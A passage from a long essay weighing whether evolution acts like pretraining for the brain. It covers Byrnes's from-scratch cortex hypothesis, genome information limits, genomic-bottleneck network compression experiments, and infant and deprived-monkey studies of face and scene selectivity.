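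It also makes the output weights hard to inherit. The useful cell might be number 17 in one animal and number 402 in its sibling. A gene that set cell 17's output weight to −2 would help the first animal but make its sibling respond wrongly. So natural selection could not preset the weights, even if an animal would benefit from having them at birth.

The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain. The hippocampus and layer 4 of many cortical areas also have granule cells. Byrnes thinks each one receives a random selection of the nearby inputs. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of their equivalent cells. Storing a single bit for each granule cell in the human cerebellum would take about six gigabytes, and the human genome holds less than one.

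A commenter called Jan accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex. Neighbouring cells in layer 4 often respond to similar things, such as edges at similar angles, so an output neuron that samples a neighbourhood at random will receive roughly the same signal whichever cells it reaches. Evolution could then preset the weight from the neighbourhood as a whole. Jan added that connections from layer 4 to the layers above do not look random, and that neurons in animals deprived of sight still prefer edges at particular angles. The argument also does not cover the motor cortex, which has no distinct layer of granule cells.

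Given Jan's objection, the argument is strongest for the cerebellum, which matters less to the dispute because, as Byrnes himself says, people can live independently and hold down a job without one. In the cortex, random mixing may prevent evolution from setting weights cell by cell, but it does not rule out coarser presets.

### Explanatory success and the problem of smell

Byrnes says that most of his confidence in the hypothesis comes from using it. For years he has assumed it while trying to explain facts from psychology and neuroscience. Whenever the cortex does something useful, he has to ask how it learned to do that and from what signal. He expected that a false assumption would soon leave him unable to explain the facts, but he reports finding explanations that are elegant as well as consistent with the hypothesis.

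This is weak evidence for anyone else, because Byrnes is judging his own explanations and has no tally of failures. The hypothesis is also flexible, because if an innate behaviour seems to come from the cortex, he can look for a brainstem circuit that might produce it instead. A fair test needs a behaviour whose circuit researchers have traced.

Mice avoid the odours of predators they have never met. On Byrnes's view, information about these odours must reach the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through a region that learns from scratch. *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023) reports only one study of such a direct route in mammals, which probably concerned hunger. Byrnes gave a 50 percent chance that direct routes exist, and a 60 percent chance that further reading would lead him to move part of the amygdala out of the group of regions that learn from scratch. He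 later found a second study of a direct route, and a promising group of cells that seem to respond to predator odours and send signals to another region he considers innate.

Other researchers had already traced innate reactions to smells to a region that is awkward for his view. Root and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour*, found that these reactions in mice require a fixed pathway from the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, to the cortical amygdala. Howe, Chan and colleagues, in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, used light to switch on neurons there. Stimulating the front of the region made mice avoid a place, and stimulating the back attracted them. Recordings from 345 neurons showed that the region represents which odour is present, but not whether it is good or bad.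 Whether a mouse approaches or avoids an odour seems to depend on where the active neurons send their signals. Neurons at the front mostly connect to another part of the amygdala, and those at the back mostly connect to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

Byrnes lists the nucleus accumbens among the learning regions, so innate attraction appears to depend on two regions that he would expect to be useless before learning. He has suggested that some striatum-like regions might start as simple relays that pass signals on unchanged, then change with learning. That could reconcile the circuit diagram with innate attraction, but a relay that triggers the right reaction from the start does not learn from scratch by his definition.

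Evidence from smell also gives him some support. The Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* contrasts the cortical amygdala with the piriform cortex, which handles learned reactions to odours. Inputs are scattered across the piriform cortex, as his argument about random mixing would predict. The cortical amygdala may therefore be one of the small exceptions he expected, but it shows that part of the cortex can have useful wiring from the start when a fixed reaction is valuable enough.

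### When is a brain initialised?

Jan also asked what it means for a brain to be "randomly initialized". A programmer fills a network with random numbers before training it, but a brain has no separate initialization step, because neurons are still moving into place and forming their first synapses while their activity strengthens some connections and removes others. Jan listed possible starting points from the first fold of nervous tissue in the embryo to graduation from college, and concluded that where to draw the line between initial wiring and refinement is a matter of taste.

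Byrnes answered by asking whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, would look like a program that learns from scratch. Jan agreed that it might, and that the details evolution added to the cortex might not be strictly necessary. This makes the hypothesis clearer as a claim about what kind of algorithm the cortex runs, but it does not help a biologist decide whether a particular synapse in a newborn is initial wiring or the result of learning.

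Jan also thought that a brain would need strong built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, to learn so much in so little time, and so argued against learning from scratch. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network has strong built-in assumptions but starts with random weights, so it learns from scratch just as a fully connected network does.

Jan conceded the point but asked what was gained by keeping the bias out of the weights. A learning rule could set every weight to its adult value in one step, but it would have to contain all those values, so it could not fit in the genome. A modest version is more plausible. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina, and Byrnes accepts that they may serve as artificial training data. A cortex trained on them would have learned from scratch, but from data that the genome provided.

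### What the view rules out

Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because a pretrained network is useful as soon as it is switched on. His hypothesis still allows evolution to help in many ways.

| What a child might inherit | Compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis? |
|---|---|
| A cortical area that recognises faces before any learning | No |
| A crude face detector in the brainstem | Yes |
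| Cortical wiring that makes some patterns easier to learn than others | Yes |
| Different learning rules and rewards for different cortical areas | Yes |
| Cortical weights that do nothing useful at first but speed up learning | Yes by his definition, but not if the weights are random |

The last row matters for the comparison with meta-learning. The networks that Midler and Vazquez evolved learned faster but had no head start. Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch concerns only whether first outputs are useful, so these networks meet it. But he also says that the adjustable values in the learning regions start out random, which would mean that evolution could not tune them at all. The evidence for this stronger claim is mostly the argument from random mixing, which is weakest for the cortex.

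On either version, the cortex gets no head start from evolution, so any inherited advantage in cortical skills must come from faster learning or better experience. For instance, a brainstem that draws a baby's attention to voices improves the data, D, that the cortex receives.

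## How much the genome can carry into the brain

Patel and Byrnes both argue that the human genome is too small to hold a brain's worth of trained weights. The calculation is short, but it is easy to infer more from it than it supports.

### Counting the bits

DNA has four letters, so each letter can carry two bits. The three billion letters of the human genome can therefore carry at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows a whole byte for each letter.) Zador compares this with the space needed to list the brain's connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so it takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, to name the neuron that a synapse connects to. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, there are 10¹⁴ synapses to list:

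37 bits × 10¹⁴ synapses = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than these figures give.

A more compact list of connections would not help much. The order of a neuron's 1,000 targets does not matter, and ignoring it reduces the list to about 28 bits per synapse, but recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits back. A bigger genome would not solve the problem either. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, and even that would be about 15,000 times too small.

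The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with a yes-or-no entry for every pair of neurons would take 302², or about 91,000 bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, point out that the worm's genome has about 100 million letters and so can hold 200 million bits, over 2,000 times what the table needs. The worm could therefore inherit a complete list of its connections, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has 14 billion times as many synapses.

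Much of the human genome may carry no useful information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, say that less than 15 percent of it is under detectable selection, citing a study by Rands and colleagues that put the share at 8.2 percent. At two bits per letter, 8.2 percent of the genome comes to about 62 megabytes. This part probably carries less than that, since many of its letters could change without affecting what it does. But Hledík and colleagues think the rest of the genome could hold considerable information, spread so thinly that selection on any one letter is too weak to detect. The genome's total information has to cover the liver, the skeleton and the immune system as well as the brain.

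### What a shortage of bits rules out

The calculation shows that the genome cannot list an arbitrary set of connections. Genomes of six billion bits can specify at most 2^(6 × 10⁹) different brains. This is a tiny fraction of all the ways to wire 10¹¹ neurons, but it is still an enormous number, and some of those brains may contain a great deal of knowledge. Even 62 megabytes can hold about ten million words of plain text.

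A short rule can also produce a very large network. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador's more interesting example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The rules fit on a page, but the resulting network may have millions of weights, and finding them takes a vast amount of computing. The example therefore shows how a small genome could lead to a skilled adult, but not that a newborn could already have the skill.

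The genome has enough capacity to specify an architecture, as the architecture-search view requires. Granier and colleagues' blueprints for 180 cortical areas would need about eight kilobytes. The genome also has room for a learning rule, as the meta-learning view requires, since people can write one in a few lines. The pretraining comparison is more demanding because it requires a compact rule that produces weights useful at birth. Shuvaev and colleagues say that the simple rules in most models of brain development do not produce such weights. These rules can build repeated modules in the retina or visual cortex, but they cannot give a spider the ability to spin a web.

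### How fast selection can add information

The genome's size limits what it can store. A separate limit is how quickly natural selection can put useful information there.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how improbable a genome would be if its letters were random. He showed that this information grows in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. His estimate of the load implies a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated a total gain on the order of 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

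Later writers reached similar limits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that the information expressed in part of an organism typically grows by "a small fraction of a bit per generation". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argues for a slightly looser limit. If each couple has 16 children and only two can survive to reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight, which amounts to three bits of information. Yudkowsky estimates about one bit per generation for mammals, shared among all the genes under selection in the population.

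These limits are too strict when animals mate, as David MacKay argued in a 2003 textbook on information theory. Suppose that a genome has 10,000 positions, each equally likely to be right or wrong. Most individuals will have within about 50 of the average 5,000 right. If only the half with the most right positions breed, the parents will average about 40 more than the population, and so will their children. Mating also reshuffles the genes, so the children vary enough for selection to produce a similar gain again. In MacKay's model, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the genome's length. However, the 40 extra right positions amount to less than 40 bits of information, because each right version has risen only from 50 to 50.4 percent of the population.

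Hledík and colleagues count such small shifts by asking how far selection changes the probabilities of the different populations that evolution might produce. They prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures, in bits, how unequally individuals reproduce. If half of them have all the offspring, C is 1.

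This bound can be N times higher than the older ones, but a population gets near it only when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one individual in an asexual population of 100 carries a useful mutation. The mutation is certain to take over at once only if no other individual breeds. C is then log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and the population gains 6.6 bits of information, although the bound would allow 660. Most of the selection has gone into making the mutation spread implausibly fast. Weak selection only makes the mutation more likely to take over, but it gains up to N bits for each unit of C. Kimura and Worden left out chance, so they derived the limit for strong selection.

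In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 genes affected a single trait in a population of only 40. Each gene held 0.088 bits, for a total of 88 bits. Selection maintained this information against mutation even though individuals reproduced almost equally (C was 0.0012).

For a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. A million generations could then produce 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone some of the gains. The rate for our ancestors could therefore be anywhere from well below one bit per generation to several hundred.

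| Quantity | Bits | Size as a computer file |
|---|---|---|
| List of all the synapses in a human brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 460 terabytes |
| Whole human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 750 megabytes |
| 8.2 percent of the genome | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 62 megabytes |
| Kimura's estimate for 500 million years | 10⁸ | 12.5 megabytes |
| 600 bits per generation for 4,000 generations | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 300 kilobytes |
| Table of connections in a roundworm | 9 × 10⁴ | 11 kilobytes |

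The fifth row covers roughly the 100,000 years since modern human behaviour appeared. Its figure is 60 times the five kilobytes you get by assuming ten bits per generation, but still very small. Whatever genes contribute to reading or algebra must therefore come almost entirely from much older adaptations. This supports Sutskever's view that mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to explain, whereas knowledge about space, objects or faces had hundreds of millions of years to accumulate.

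### A small network that wires a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through a genomic bottleneck, Zador's name for the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain. They used a small artificial network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, which represents the molecules on its surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the connection strengths in the large network.

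The two networks improved together:

1. Shuvaev and colleagues started the large network with random weights and trained it for a while on a task.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could.
3. They gave the large network the small network's approximate weights as its new starting point, and went back to training it. In the image experiments, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

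The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, or weights, and reached about 98 percent accuracy with ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 weights, 322 times fewer, generated weights for the large network, which then scored 94 percent before any training of its own. With random weights, a network scores 10 percent. When the small network had only 613 weights, the large one still scored 79 percent.

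This shows that useful starting weights can come from a description hundreds of times smaller than the weights, which is good evidence for one part of the pretraining comparison. The small network is also a compact wiring rule of the kind Zador describes, and it sets the strengths of connections as well as their layout.

It is less clear that the result applies to the human brain, where the description would have to be 600,000 times smaller than a full list. Artificial networks also tend to be redundant, and Shuvaev and colleagues mention that engineers can often remove 90 percent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. They argue that their method should do better as networks grow, because the labels need not be stored. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label, so the smallest possible genome grows very slowly. But this shows only that a small genome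 could distinguish all the neurons, not that it could wire them into a useful network.

### A head start without faster learning

The second image task used CIFAR-10, the colour pictures that Real and colleagues used in their architecture search. The large network was convolutional, with nine layers and about 1.4 million weights, and a separate small network generated each layer's weights. With 92-fold compression, the large network scored 76 percent before training, compared with 89 percent after full training from random weights. With 361-fold compression, it still scored 56 percent.

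The inherited weights let these networks skip the early part of training but did not make them learn any faster after that. Shuvaev and colleagues shifted each learning curve sideways until it began at the point where a network trained from random weights had the same score, and the curves then matched. A network that began at 76 percent improved from there just as one that started from random weights does once it has reached 76 percent.

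In a control experiment on the handwritten digits, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights that the small network had generated, so that each connection received a strength meant for another. Accuracy fell to chance, as expected, but the network then learned much faster than one with standard random weights. So the mix of strong and weak weights helped learning even when the weights were in the wrong places.

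| Starting weights | Task | Head start? | Faster learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the small network | CIFAR-10 | Yes, 76 percent against 10 | No |
| Generated, then shuffled | Handwritten digits | No, at chance | Yes |

The CIFAR-10 result is what one would expect if evolution were like pretraining in the narrow sense of supplying a skill. It does not help explain why people learn quickly, since a newborn has no vocabulary or reading ability to build on. The shuffled weights behave more like the product of meta-learning, because they improve learning without containing any skill. A genome would also need only a few numbers to specify their overall mix of strengths.

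A network with shuffled weights is random in the sense Byrnes needs for his claim that the cortex starts out random, because its first outputs are useless and no connection has a strength chosen for it. But evolution could still tune the range from which the random strengths come. Byrnes argues from random mixing that genes cannot preset the weight of an individual cell, which does not count against tuning the range. The shuffled weights were a single control on an easy task, so they do not show that such tuning would speed up a brain.

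### When compressed weights help with a new task

On the simplest images, compression did not help a network learn a related task. Shuvaev and colleagues had expected it to help by keeping the network's most general features. They used the small network trained on handwritten digits to start a network that had to recognise items of clothing, such as shirts and shoes. This network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that the digits were too easy to require any general knowledge of images.

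The CIFAR-10 networks did better when their next task was to read house numbers in street photographs. A network that started with random weights took about 20 passes through the data to learn this. A network that started with a full copy of the trained CIFAR-10 weights took one pass, and so did a network that started with generated weights, even though it received 92 times fewer numbers from the old task than the full copy did.

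Shuvaev and colleagues then transferred a few layers at a time. When they transferred only the first layer, the network with generated weights reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, while the one with directly copied weights took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to contain features useful for many kinds of image, while the last layers seem to contain details specific to the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The early visual systems of different animal species are also more alike than the later stages.

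The generated weights gave only a head start on the pictures used to produce them, but greatly shortened training on house numbers. Training on cats and aeroplanes should not help a network name digits before it trains on them, but both tasks involve edges and shapes. The faster training is the best support in the study for the idea that evolution sped up human learning by supplying starting weights. An inherited feature detector could count as stored knowledge for an ancestor's task and as an inductive bias for a new one. How much it helps depends on how similar the tasks are, as the failure with clothing shows.

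The compressed first layer also transferred better than an exact copy, which supports Zador's view that a bottleneck can be an advantage.

### Video games and a simulated cheetah

Shuvaev and colleagues also compressed networks that learn from rewards, which is closer to an animal's situation than learning from labelled pictures. In BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, the large network had 3.3 million weights. With 492-fold compression, it played its first games almost as well as a fully trained network, and its score held up until compression reached about 3,500-fold. Space Invaders gave similar results. These are the study's highest compression figures, but they are less impressive than they look, because full training only doubled the BeamRider score of an untrained network.

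HalfCheetah is a harder task, in which a simulated animal must run forward as fast as it can. The network controlling the animal has only 6,092 weights, and Shuvaev and colleagues mostly studied it at 4.9-fold compression. At that compression, the cheetah ran well on its first attempt, while one with random weights flailed in place.

Compression also changed how the cheetah moved. After thousands of attempts, uncompressed networks often earned the reward in odd ways, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. The compressed networks always ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50 percent, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. Fully trained uncompressed networks recovered much more slowly because their odd techniques no longer worked.

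Both kinds of network began badly under the new gravity, so this looks like faster learning without a head start. But the comparison was with networks that had bad habits to unlearn, so it does not show that compressed weights are better than random ones in the new conditions. It does suggest that a small genome favours simple solutions, and that simple solutions are easier to adapt. If so, inherited skills could be useful in a changing world even without selection for fast learning.

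### Gradients in place of natural selection

Shuvaev and colleagues describe their two stages of training as an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of learning, but they used gradient descent for both. They also used what the large network had learned to improve the small one. They acknowledge that this is a form of Lamarckian evolution and is biologically unrealistic, but they defend it as efficient and argue that the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution, partly through the Baldwin effect.

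The experiments therefore show that small genomes with these properties exist, but not that natural selection could find them. Even gradient descent did not work unaided on CIFAR-10, because a small network with random weights generated a large network that could not be trained. Shuvaev and colleagues had to phase in the generated weights over the early rounds. They also chose the convolutional layout by hand and did not count it in the genome.

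Granier and colleagues describe a more natural search by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022), who used an evolutionary method to adjust the probability of connections between different types of cell. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without learning. This method is closer to what a genome could plausibly do, because it sets probabilities for whole types of cell and leaves individual connections to chance.

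Barabási and colleagues (2023) used a different kind of bottleneck, in which every neuron has a profile of active genes and a small table gives the effect of each pair of genes on a connection. For 1,000 neurons and 20 genes, the table has 400 entries, while a full set of weights has a million. The profiles take up far more space than the table, and that space grows with the number of neurons. A real embryo would have to generate the profiles as it develops.

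Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to short-term memory. One of their tasks is to determine whether the last few digits in a string of ones and zeros contain an odd or even number of ones. For each extra digit the network has to remember, it adds a copy of a module of 20 to 80 neurons. A small network generates the connections between modules. With 80-neuron modules and a memory of 40 digits, there are about 243,000 of these connections, but the small network needs only about 3,000 adjustable numbers, by a count of its parts. Adding more modules barely changes the number needed, because each new set of connections is similar to the last.

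Networks wired this way were also less sensitive to random damage when the modules were small. However, Hamidi and colleagues define learning efficiency as the difficulty of the task divided by the number of weights trained, which is different from sample efficiency, which depends on the amount of data. Some of their small networks were also slow to start learning, depending on their random initial weights. They too trained everything with gradients, though they suggest trying evolutionary methods next.

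### The genome as a generative model

In all of these experiments, something small generates something large. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue in *The Genomic Code* that the genome relates to the whole organism in the same way. They reject the common comparison with a blueprint because no stretch of DNA corresponds to a body part such as an elbow, the way each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building. They also think "program" suggests an orderly list of instructions, which nobody has found in the genome.

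Mitchell and Cheney instead compare the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a type of network that learns to produce new examples of something, such as pictures of horses. The encoder compresses each picture into a narrow layer with few units, and the decoder turns the contents of this layer back into a picture. Since the layer has no room for every pixel, the network has to represent what horses have in common. The numbers in the layer are called latent variables. In this comparison, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables, and the growth of an embryo is the decoder.

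DNA works mainly by determining which molecules stick to each other. Genes encode proteins that switch other genes on or off, and the strength of these effects depends on how tightly each protein binds to particular stretches of DNA. Genes therefore form a network of their own, with binding strengths as its weights. This network makes some paths of development more likely than others, but it doesn't specify every detail of the body. The physics of folding proteins and moving cells determines much of the remaining detail without taking up any space in the genome.

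The comparison with generative networks explains how a trait can depend on thousands of genes and still evolve separately from other traits. In some networks that generate faces, a user can change a person's age without changing anything else, although no single latent variable represents age. Animal breeders can similarly change one trait while leaving others mostly unchanged. This helps explain how evolution can adjust an innate skill without a separate gene for each part of it.

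Mitchell and Cheney also identify places where the comparison fails. An embryo has to build its decoder as it grows, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently, whereas an autoencoder's decoder is fixed. Variety in this type of autoencoder comes from random choices among latent variables. In an embryo it comes from noise in the decoding, so even genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions turn out differently. This noise is a further reason to doubt that evolution could specify synapses one by one, whatever the size of the genome. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how evolution assigns credit for a success to particular genes, a problem that gradients solve for an artificial network.

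Their account is an analogy for development in general and does not estimate how much an animal knows at birth, but it suggests a more exact way to compare evolution to pretraining. In this version, evolution trained a network over hundreds of millions of years, and the network's weights are the binding strengths between genes and proteins. Each child inherits these weights ready to use, and the network helps build the child's synapses.

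## What the cortex can do before experience

Shuvaev and colleagues showed that a small genome could in principle give a large network useful starting weights. We can test whether evolution does this in the cortex by studying newborn brains. If it does, parts of the cortex should work usefully before an animal has had the relevant experience. If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes believes, whatever a newborn does well should come from the brainstem and other regions below the cortex.

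Researchers can rarely run this test cleanly. Animals begin to learn before birth, and most babies that researchers scan have been looking around for months. Scans also show only what the cortex responds to, but Byrnes's definition depends on whether the cortex's outputs help the animal.

### Maps in newborn monkeys

Many areas of a primate's visual cortex contain a retinotopic map, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) looked for these maps in two macaques aged 10 and 18 days, using functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood supply that accompany neural activity. Videos produced hardly any response in the cortex at this age, apart from a weak one in part of the first visual area. So Arcaro and Livingstone recorded spontaneous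 activity and checked which places became more and less active together, as connected places tend to do.

The researchers divided the first visual area into eight bands, from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees, and matched each point elsewhere in the visual cortex to the band whose activity it followed most closely. The resulting map differed by an average of only 2.2 degrees from the one they measured directly in the same monkeys at more than 18 months old.

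Older macaques also have face patches, small regions that respond more to faces than to other things. These two monkeys developed them only at about 200 days old. But the place where one patch would later form was already linked mainly to the centre of gaze, and monkeys tend to look directly at faces.

Two infant monkeys are a small sample, and both had been able to see for more than a week. They probably did not learn the maps by looking, because videos barely activated most of their visual cortex. However, electrode recordings in other infant monkeys have detected responses that scans may miss.

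The maps keep neighbouring points together, much as a convolutional layer does, but contain no facts about particular objects. This fits the comparison with architecture search and is also compatible with Byrnes's view. The pretraining comparison requires evidence that the cortex can tell one kind of thing from another before it has had a chance to learn the difference.

### Faces, places and shopping trolleys

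Human adults have cortical areas that respond selectively to faces, to bodies and to scenes such as rooms and landscapes. Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, scanned six babies aged about four to six months. The layout of the babies' cortical responses resembled an adult's, but no region responded more strongly to faces or scenes than to objects.

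In *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tried again with a head coil designed for babies, which picks up a clearer signal. They recruited 87 infants, obtained usable scans from 52 aged two to nine months, and based their main results on 26. For each baby, they used part of the data to find the points in the cortex that responded most to faces. In the rest of the data, those points again responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. Points chosen the same way for scenes and for bodies also responded most to their own category.

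Kosakowski and colleagues also checked whether simple visual features could explain the results. Faces have curves and few fine details, so a region that responds most strongly to such features might seem selective for faces. The face area responded more to faces than to the videos of objects or the swirling patterns shown between videos, even though both had more of these features. The scene area was more puzzling because it responded about as much to the swirling patterns as to scenes.

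*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024) pooled scans from 65 infants, 33 of whom had enough usable data for the strictest analysis. Even the youngest group, aged two to five months, had selective responses to faces in three regions, including one in the prefrontal cortex. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, which measured electrical activity from the scalp, found responses to faces only after four months. Scalp recordings locate activity much less precisely than scans, so they could miss a small region.

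By two months, a baby has seen a lot of faces. Faces may also be a special case, since ancestors who recognised them had an advantage. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided faces in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. For this study, from Rhodri Cusack's group, they scanned 130 babies at about two months and had enough data to analyse 101. The babies saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping trolleys. They then compared the patterns of activity that different pictures produced in the babies' higher visual cortex. If the cortex represents cats as a category, pictures of two different cats should produce more similar patterns than pictures of a cat and a tree.

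The babies' patterns did group pictures by category, even after O'Doherty and colleagues allowed for size, colour, elongation and compactness. The patterns also separated living things from objects, a distinction that does not show up in where babies look until about ten months. It grew stronger with age:

| Group | Number analysed | Correlation with a living/non-living division |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 101 | 0.20 |
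| Nine months | 44 | 0.55 |
| Adults | 17 | 0.66 |

Evolution cannot have supplied a category for shopping trolleys. If babies inherit anything that helps them group pictures of trolleys, it must be general visual features that suit trolleys as well as cats. O'Doherty and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs matched the babies' patterns better than the same network with random weights. This suggests that a two-month-old's visual cortex is not in the random initial state that learning from scratch assumes. Learning during those two months could explain the result, and O'Doherty and colleagues leave that possibility open. But they doubt that experience explains everything, because babies at this age see blurred images with poor colour.

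O'Doherty and colleagues plan to compare the premature and full-term babies in their sample, which could help to show whether categories come from visual experience or from maturation. They counted age from the baby's due date, and 29 of the 130 two-month-olds were born prematurely. A baby born six weeks early has had six more weeks of sight than a full-term baby of the same corrected age. The premature babies should therefore be ahead if categories come from experience, and level with the others if they come from maturation. Medical problems linked to premature birth could hide an advantage, so finding the premature babies ahead would be more informative than finding no difference.

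In *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much relevant experience babies have by texting 222 parents and carers at random times to ask whether the child had just been moving or carried about. From the replies, they calculated that a baby of about three and a half months has spent 286 waking hours in motion, including 147 hours facing forwards.

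Scans of 32 infants aged two to nine months showed that all three of the scene areas known in adults already responded more to scenes than to other things. This preference was present in the 22 infants who could not yet crawl, so babies do not need to move around on their own to develop it. It was also present in the younger half of the sample and did not clearly increase with age. If babies learned it gradually from what they see, it should increase, but scans of individual babies are too noisy to rule out an increase.

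Kamps and colleagues conclude that any learning must happen within about 100 days, or that babies need little or no visual experience. Learning that fast is possible, since a network trained on 200 hours of video from one child's head camera reached 70 percent of the accuracy of a standard model. But that child was older and could see more clearly than the babies in question.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

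Two groups have raised monkeys without letting them see faces, which researchers cannot do with human babies. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept ten Japanese macaques from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys were then shown photographs, they looked at faces more than objects and could tell individual faces apart. Zador and the review *Face processing in animal models* both cite this preference as evidence of innate structure.

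For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three rhesus macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, played with their keepers every day, and could hear and smell other monkeys. The researchers began showing them blocks of faces in the scanner when they were between 151 and 225 days old, and compared the three with four monkeys that had grown up among other monkeys.

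The four ordinary monkeys had the usual face patches. The three deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or none. The deprived monkeys' visual cortex had not failed in general, because their retinotopic maps and their patches for bodies, scenes and hands were normal. They had more cortex devoted to hands than the ordinary monkeys, averaging 311 selective points against 202.

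Arcaro and colleagues also tracked the monkeys' gaze on 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. The ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces, while the deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, which were probably the most interesting moving things in their daily lives. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces, and add that, by Sugita's own statistics, the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not significant. That weakens Sugita's case, but a non-significant result from so few animals does not show that they had no preference.

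Both main results can be true because Sugita measured behaviour and Arcaro and colleagues scanned the cortex. A crude brainstem detector of the kind Byrnes proposes could turn a monkey's eyes towards anything resembling a face, even if the monkey had no face patches. In a 2018 letter, Livingstone's laboratory supported the idea that regions below the cortex control early looking at faces, but rejected an inborn face template. In their tests of looking, Sugita paired faces with objects, while Arcaro and colleagues paired faces with hands. A weak inborn preference for faces could therefore show up in Sugita's test but be outweighed by a learned interest in hands in the other.

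In *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017), Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues followed four normally raised monkeys from infancy and found that face patches emerged gradually. At about a month, regions that would later respond more to faces than to objects responded equally to both. The deprived monkeys might still have been born with face patches and lost them through disuse, but Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such patches in newborns. Anyone who favors the disuse explanation therefore has to assume that the patches are present at birth but do not yet respond like face patches, which makes the explanation very hard to test.

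Face patches appear in roughly the same places in every normal monkey. Arcaro and colleagues explain this by where monkeys look, not by an inborn idea of a face. A monkey learns that faces matter and looks straight at them, so faces repeatedly activate the parts of the inherited visual map that represent the centre of gaze. Synapses there strengthen, and a patch forms. A later review from the same laboratory, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, notes that heavy training on unnatural stimuli also produces patches in consistent places. Kosakowski and colleagues suggest that inherited long-range connections matter too. In children who cannot yet read, the pattern of these connections predicts where a reading area will later form.

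In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network on pictures without faces. The network could still tell faces apart, and some of its units preferred faces, though less selectively than in a network trained with faces. General visual learning can therefore produce some selectivity for faces. A baby's response to faces does not necessarily show that evolution supplied a face detector, and Sugita's monkeys might have told faces apart by using what they had learned from other objects.

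Human babies seem to have face-selective cortex by two to five months, but monkeys take more than six months, even though they grow up much faster. This could be a real difference between the species or a result of the different ways researchers defined and measured selectivity.

### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

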